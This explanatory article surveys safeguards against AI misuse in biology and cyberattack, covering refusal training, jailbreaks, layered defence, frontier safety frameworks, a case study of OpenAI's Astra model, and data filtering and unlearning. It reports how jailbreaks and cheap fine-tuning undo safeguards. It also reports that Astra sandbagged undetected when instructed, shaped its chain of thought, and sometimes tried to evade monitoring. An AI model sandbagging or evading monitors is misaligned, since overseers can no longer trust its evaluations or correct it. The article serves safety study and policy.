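# Guardrails and circuit breakers for dangerous AI capabilities before wide release

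## What are guardrails and circuit breakers for, and what kinds are there?

Guardrails, also called safeguards, are measures that keep people from using an AI model's dangerous capabilities. A capability is dangerous if it could materially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. These are general-purpose language models, so a model that drafts letters and corrects spreadsheets may also be able to explain a laboratory protocol or search a program for security flaws. Before a wide release, developers test how much dangerous help a model can give. They withhold some models, and for others they try to remove the capability, train the model not to use it, block it with controls outside the model, or reserve it for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

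"Circuit breaker" has two meanings in this field, both borrowed from the switch that cuts an overloaded electrical circuit. In technical papers, it is a training method that alters a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. In policy debates, it can also mean an emergency stop, or halt, in which a company or government suspends training, internal use or release. The training method works automatically while the model is generating an answer, whereas people must agree to a halt and can later reverse it.

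### One body of knowledge, two uses

Deleting a dangerous capability from a model would also remove useful knowledge, because most of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) surveys practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, and covers weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack and harmful autonomous behaviour by models. The Forum explains that data on biological sequences and pathogens lets a model help with vaccines but could also let it help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Removing all such material would badly degrade the model for science, medicine and security. The removal would also be incomplete, since a model can combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques and arrive at something harmful that no single document contained.

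The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, gives examples of capabilities that can be used for both protection and harm. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, a skill useful to both vaccine and weapons laboratories. In an early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. In a competition on automated software defence held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. A list of such flaws helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them, and the wording of a request often doesn't reveal which the person intends.

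### Who is to be stopped

How much a safeguard achieves depends on what the person trying to misuse the model already has. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the model than with the other means available to them. Novices lack expertise, and a model can supply some of it, including practical knowledge that people normally learn in the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out, or gave early warning of, meaningful help towards chemical or biological weapons. The evidence on novices was mixed when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it. One study found substantial help on harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks, compared with internet access alone, while earlier studies, often with small samples, had found little or no effect. Novices would still have to obtain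 equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

Skilled people need fewer answers from a model than novices do, and their questions look more like ordinary research, so the same safeguards probably catch them less often. Whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or mainly brings in newcomers is disputed. Organised criminals already buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground markets. Groups linked to states have used commercial models to analyse published software vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. But a state with its own laboratories and programmers loses much less than a novice does when a company's model refuses to help, which is a good reason to judge these safeguards mainly by how well they stop non-state actors.

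### Training, weights and activations

Some safeguards alter a language model's weights, and others read its activations. A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, and they change with every word.

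Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no built-in restraint. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, and reward it for outputs preferred by human raters or by other AI models working from written principles. Using these methods to teach a model to decline dangerous requests is called refusal training.

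Refusal training is brittle because it changes what a model tends to say but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it. It is also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user might rework a prompt to get nerve agent instructions that the model had refused to give. Clifford reports in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, that users jailbroke that model within 24 hours of release, even though OpenAI had spent six months on its safety and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%.

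Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. One public initiative alone gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But developers can learn only from attacks they have seen, and training a model to refuse more often also makes it decline legitimate medical questions.

### Measuring how safeguards fail

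A universal jailbreak works on most or all dangerous requests in a domain. For example, the same technique might get answers to nine out of ten test questions about biological weapons. This matters more than a jailbreak that works on only one request, because a weapons project raises many questions, and someone who needs a new trick for each may well give up or attract attention.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the harmful output, so 12 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%. The rate means little without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, but even if each attempt were independent, a success rate of just under 7%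 per attempt would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5).

Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake, such as a nurse's question about treating anthrax. These can outnumber correct blocks because almost all users are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches every malicious request but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 101 of every 10,000 requests, and about 100 of those would be harmless. In cybersecurity, many of the people blocked would be defenders.

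### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls everything between a user's request and the answer. It can filter both, read the model's activations, keep logs and close accounts, and it can change these safeguards after release. Users lose some independence, however. ekr (2026) points out in *ai security policy* that they have to send their data to the company and trust the company with it.

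Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so users decide which safeguards to keep. Clifford observes that changing a few lines of code can often disable the filters, and cites a study that reversed the safety fine-tuning of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. Once the filters are gone, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, and the developer cannot recall a model after people have copied it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that estimate is right, the safeguards around a hosted model may keep a capability scarce only for months, unless the developers of open-weight models also hold it back.

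### The kinds of safeguard, in the order in which they act

The earliest safeguards limit what the model knows. Developers can filter dangerous documents out of the pre-training data, or try afterwards to make the model "unlearn" a subject. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum considered the effectiveness of these methods unsettled, and noted that a user can restore missing knowledge through the prompt or further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment, citing emerging research in which the choice of pre-training data built strong safeguards into models.

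The next group of methods shapes the model's behaviour through refusal training, adversarial training and circuit breakers in the technical sense. The group after that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that detects danger in a request or an answer, while a probe is a very small classifier that uses the main model's activations instead of its text. When either one flags a problem, the system can refuse, end the session, call in a human reviewer or fall back to a less capable model. Access control determines who may use which capability. A developer might start with a few supervised partners and add more users in stages, or might offer tiered access, under which a verified vaccine researcher gets answers that the general public does not.

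A halt is the last resort. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes companies that set risk thresholds, commit to particular safeguards at each, and prepare in advance to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the technical means governments would need to coordinate a halt across developers.

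Two overviews of the field cover most of this topic: the Frontier Model Forum's and *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the governance institute GovAI and the Safe AI Forum published in August 2026.

| Safeguard | Frontier Model Forum | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Capability limitation | Pre-training data filtering (model level) |
| Shaping how it behaves | Behavioural alignment | Post-training techniques (model level) |
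| Detecting and blocking | Detection and intervention | Monitoring (deployment level) |
| Controlling access | Access control | Access control (deployment level) |
| Testing before release, with a possible halt | Outside the five categories; part of each company's safety framework | Pre-deployment evaluations (governance level) |
| Helping outside defenders | Supporting ecosystem | No category |

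Both taxonomies have five categories, but they disagree about the fifth. GovAI counts testing as a safeguard because the results decide whether a model is released and on what conditions. The Forum treats tests as a way to show that a model needs safeguards and, later, whether those safeguards work. Its fifth category is helping others improve their defences, for example through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The two also group model-level safeguards differently. The Forum sorts them by aim, so it puts unlearning beside data filtering, even though unlearning happens after the initial training. GovAI sorts by training stage, so unlearning would more naturally fall under post-training in its scheme. GovAI covers only extreme misuse by non-state actors, whereas the Forum also includes models that misbehave on their own.

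*Position* (2026), which argues that alignment methods are also suited to censorship, compares how hard each layer is to change. Changing what a model learned in pre-training requires the full training pipeline and very large computing resources, while changing a run-time control requires little expertise and sometimes almost no computation. A developer can therefore fix a faulty filter much faster than a faulty training set, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can also remove the filter more easily than they can change what the model learned.

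### Layers

Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so developers combine them, a practice known as layered defence or defence-in-depth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) states that the layers should fail independently for this to work. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Actual systems presumably fall somewhere between. A classifier built from the model it guards may well share that model's blind spots, which is a reason to combine safeguards that work on different principles, such as a text classifier, a probe and an identity check.

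Even well-chosen layers of safeguards protect only the model they are built around. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may become obsolete once another developer trains a model of similar ability without them. Stopping an attacker from getting a biological weapon would then depend on institutions outside AI, namely the companies that screen DNA orders and the authorities that control dangerous materials.

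## How do developers decide that a model is too dangerous to release as it is?

The largest AI developers make this decision under written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. A company starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause severe harm with an AI model and how. From that it derives a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which specified safeguards become mandatory. It then tests each new model to judge whether it has reached the threshold, adds any required safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

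At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Outside experts advise but don't make the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI applied this procedure to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its highest threshold for cyberattack.

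### Threat models and thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to Astra, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability with tests and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

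Each category has two thresholds. For weapons and cyberattack they are, in shortened form:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
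| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development | Have safeguards in place during development too, and halt further development until it has specified adequate ones |

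A hardened target is a system with strong defences, such as an up-to-date web browser. OpenAI requires safeguards earlier for models at the Critical level because a model that can break into such systems is a danger to the company's own network and to other people's before any customer uses it.

The threat models also influence which failures OpenAI worries about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, assumes that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. OpenAI is therefore more concerned about sustained help than about one dangerous answer getting past one layer of defence. Its cyberattack scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars.

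The biological threshold for High compares the model with the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were common, so a company cannot argue that its model adds little because a competitor's model already gives the same help. Some other developers measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

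Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, likewise separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The companies don't all group the dangers the same way. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 set out three threat models, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list doesn't include cyberattack, one of OpenAI's three tracked categories.

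### Tests, and a trial with novices

Most testing begins with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The developer decides in advance what score will count as a warning. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to the framework, a low score on some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score is not enough to show that it has. After a high score, OpenAI turns to slower and more expensive evidence, such as assessments by experts and outside laboratories.

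One of OpenAI's biological tests has 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Scientists with doctorates wrote them from procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and set its warning threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI already treated its models as High in biology, so it still had to decide whether Astra was Critical. For this it used four newer tests, including one in which the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra did not cross the threshold in any of the four. But OpenAI says the thresholds for three of them are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also harmless substitutes for designing a pathogen, so someone has to judge how well success at them would predict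 the ability to design one.

A more direct way to measure uplift is to test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 people, in two groups of about equal size, attempt a series of biological tasks with either the help of AI models or the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% in the other group (roughly five). In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included the possibility of no effect.

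About nine people finished the work in the trial, which is too few to distinguish a useless model from one that raises the completion rate by half. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out uplift from later ones, which answer harder questions and can guide a person through longer work. Still, it is a good reason not to infer uplift directly from written tests. Models of that period, such as o3, already did better than most experts on written virology problems, but the novices with AI showed no clear advantage in finishing the work. Astra got the highest score so far on a virology test run by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk. Another trial would be needed to establish how much that would help a novice in the lab, preferably a larger one with easier intermediate goals, so that more participants get far enough to be compared.

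### Why a test can understate a capability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If they make too little, they underestimate the model. The simplest obstacle is refusal training, because a model gets no marks for a dangerous question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. On the troubleshooting test, Astra's score rises from 48.4% to 63.5% once OpenAI adjusts for refusals. For its tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI therefore also used a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer where the released model would refuse. On the protein test, that version scored lower than the ordinary model, 0.35 against 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

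A test's result also depends on the time, tools and computing power the model is given. In one test, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a web browser, using up to 64 subordinate copies and a high reasoning setting. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. Attackers can also build better tools around a model after its release, so OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of the model.

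A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and do worse on purpose, which they call sandbagging. A model that notices a test may still do its best, but if it had a reason to hide an ability, this awareness would let it choose when to hide it. Better tools and longer runs would not necessarily reveal an ability that the model was withholding.

OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, it could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch this. One way to catch sandbagging is to read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer, but Astra controls that text much better than its predecessors. In a test where models had to follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length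 cases, compared with 16.1% for its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about it.

These results show that Astra can sandbag when asked to, but not that it hid any biological or cyber skill of its own accord, and its very high cyber scores give little sign that it did. Sandbagging is a greater concern for low scores, such as those on the tests for Critical biological capability, because a model that lacked the ability and one that hid it would get similar scores. OpenAI's framework offers two remedies, which work only if testers suspect sandbagging. They can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

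### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It came to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Although the results were preliminary, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its use for dangerous actions. It also told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

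Acting before the evidence is complete makes sense if tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, because a strong but inconclusive result means the true capability may already be above the threshold. Waiting for proof would also mean developing the model for weeks without the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development. The company loses time and money if it responds to a false alarm, but if it ignores a real one, operators may lose control of a hospital network or a power grid, and no later safeguard can undo that.

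OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new monitoring it added as a precaution increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. The "cannot rule out" rule becomes less informative as benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason. Once the available tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, the rule may apply to every new model, and the decision then depends on expert judgement.

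Astra's cyber results show why experts were needed. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra's training data included some of the older flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

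The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and supervised without contributing ideas. Astra first broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

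Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large advance over the previous model, but in its tests Astra was not as successful against the best defences. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in the targets or in the effort allowed may explain why Irregular's results against the best defences were different.

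On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these results fell short, but it chose the more cautious reading. That was probably right, given how quickly Astra had found new flaws in software that many skilled people had already searched.

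### Judging the risk that remains

OpenAI may release a model it has designated Critical if it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra on 3 September. It decided that the safeguards for a model like Astra had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without anyone asking. It trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, added monitoring, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

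The framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion against a stated level of risk. At Critical, it requires a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides when it has done so. The company stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the work that met its new requirements. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, it restarted a large training run for future versions.

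Anthropic rates the remaining risk in words such as "very low" and "low". In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Such ratings are unreliable if a safeguard they count on is switched off. The same article reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters that Anthropic relied on to block help with biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

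Outside review can catch some errors of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on passages missing from the public version of the assessment, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access lets a reviewer test the reasoning behind a rating, which a reader of the public report often cannot do.

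OpenAI has since made its own reviews more frequent. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But it says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is weak wording for a check on the people who want to release the model.

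### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

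| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low marks partly reflect how demanding the standard is. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI companies cannot yet put a reliable probability on an AI-assisted epidemic. The grades also cover only what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The graders based their criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Campos, was one of them, so the benchmark reflects a particular view of good practice. The comparison among companies is harder to dismiss, because every commitment counted in the 54% had already been made by at least one of them.

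The weaknesses they found are directly relevant to decisions like the one about Astra. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most kept wide discretion over serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as promises outsiders can hold them to. Vague commitments are also hard to violate, which makes it harder for California to use its power to fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

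OpenAI proposed in December 2026 that developers adopt common capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. With shared limits, the most cautious company would lose less ground to its competitors. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such a general measure also could not distinguish a model skilled at cyberattack from one skilled at virology, so developers would still need a separate threshold for each danger. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

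## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model or removed from it?

A jailbreak is much less useful to an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous information or no longer has it. Developers can filter dangerous texts out of the training data, try to make a trained model unlearn a subject, or confine the subject to parts of the network that they can delete. In experiments on small models, filtering has kept out a good deal of specialised biology knowledge with little loss of other abilities. But anyone who has the weights and suitable texts can teach the model the subject again, for less than $100 of computing in the cases where researchers have estimated the cost. There is little evidence that any of these methods would work for knowledge of cyberattacks.

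### Filtering the training data

Pre-training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computing per document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on biology with possible weapons uses. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which judged the text as a whole. More than 91% of documents did not reach the classifier, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

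The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with filtering and some without. In the main training stage, both the "strong" and "weak" filters discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total for that stage. In a short final stage of higher-quality text, the strong filter still discarded everything flagged, while the weak filter used the classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

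| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, model sees all four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, model rates each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General benchmarks, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the answers. They did better when they saw all four answers, perhaps by using clues in the wording. On the original benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues probably remained.

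Anthropic's experiment of the same month had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which reduced the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

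The team also found that a classifier's test score did not reliably predict how well it would filter. Of six methods, the most accurate on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset. When the researchers added it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

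Companies have published few such results. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the leading laboratories reveal very little about their pre-training. OpenAI did say it had filtered the data for its 2025 open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. "Filtering" can also mean removing other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training.

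### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The main follow-up experiments of 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but they covered a range of sizes to measure how the effect changes with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn real dangerous skills. It compared removing whole documents with blanking out only the medical words and phrases.

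In the largest models, blanking out words worked far better than removing documents. A model trained with the words blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing documents was equivalent to cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn the details of a subject, which they miss if the texts about it are gone.

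*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins.

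However, the average hid large differences between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had got worse. Predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A developer who reported only the average could overlook a pathogen for which the filter had almost no effect on predictions.

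### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen texts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Researchers in earlier studies had needed only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with such safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is still not many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands.

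From the computing time O'Brien's team reported, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50. In their own largest protein model, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for $47 to $79.

Computing may cost less than obtaining good training text, which O'Brien and colleagues argue is the main obstacle. They point out that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, although they are only harmless proxies. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for language models assumes a suitable dataset and someone able to use it. The need for suitable data protects protein models less, because the sequences removed in the experiment came from a public database.

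### Unlearning

Developers apply unlearning to a finished model, so they don't have to train a new one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided both a test for unlearning and a method. Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Here too a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model with the knowledge may be unable to combine it into a weapon. Researchers still use the benchmark, though the version in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has only about 3,700 questions.

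The method, which Li and colleagues first called CUT, became known as RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It fine-tunes the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. In simplified form:

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h denotes the model's activations during fine-tuning, h₀ those of an untouched copy, u a random direction and c a fixed strength. The first part of the loss is small when hazardous text produces activations close to the random direction, so that later layers receive noise instead of meaningful input. The second part is small when the model processes all other text as before, and α sets the weight of this part. Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, also alters activations.

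RMU lowered WMDP scores significantly and mostly preserved general ability. Li and colleagues also reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple classifiers reading the activations could recover the lost knowledge. Later researchers quickly recovered much of it by fine-tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to its original level, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed another unlearning method, MaxEnt.

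Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in each experiment, but its advantage varied a good deal. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo word-level filtering as to undo RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to undo filtering of whole documents. The usual explanation for unlearning's weakness is that, as with refusal training, the knowledge stays in the network, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back.

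### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers have tried to prepare models for this kind of attack. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's activations to draw out the unwanted knowledge and train the model to suppress it anyway. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breakers. The combination resisted some prompt attacks better than circuit breakers alone, but performed about the same overall. The researchers did not test TAR, a related method designed to withstand fine-tuning, because earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made the model's language less fluent. According to their review, the best methods of this kind withstood fine-tuning on dozens or hundreds of examples.

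Even fine-tuning on harmless text can disable some safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of hazardous biology than before. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records could therefore accidentally disable the model's circuit breakers.

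The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. It didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Normally, every text a model trains on can change every weight. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the weight to reduce the model's errors. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked some of these adjustments so that texts on a chosen subject changed only a chosen region of the network. Deleting that region then removed much of the model's knowledge of the subject.

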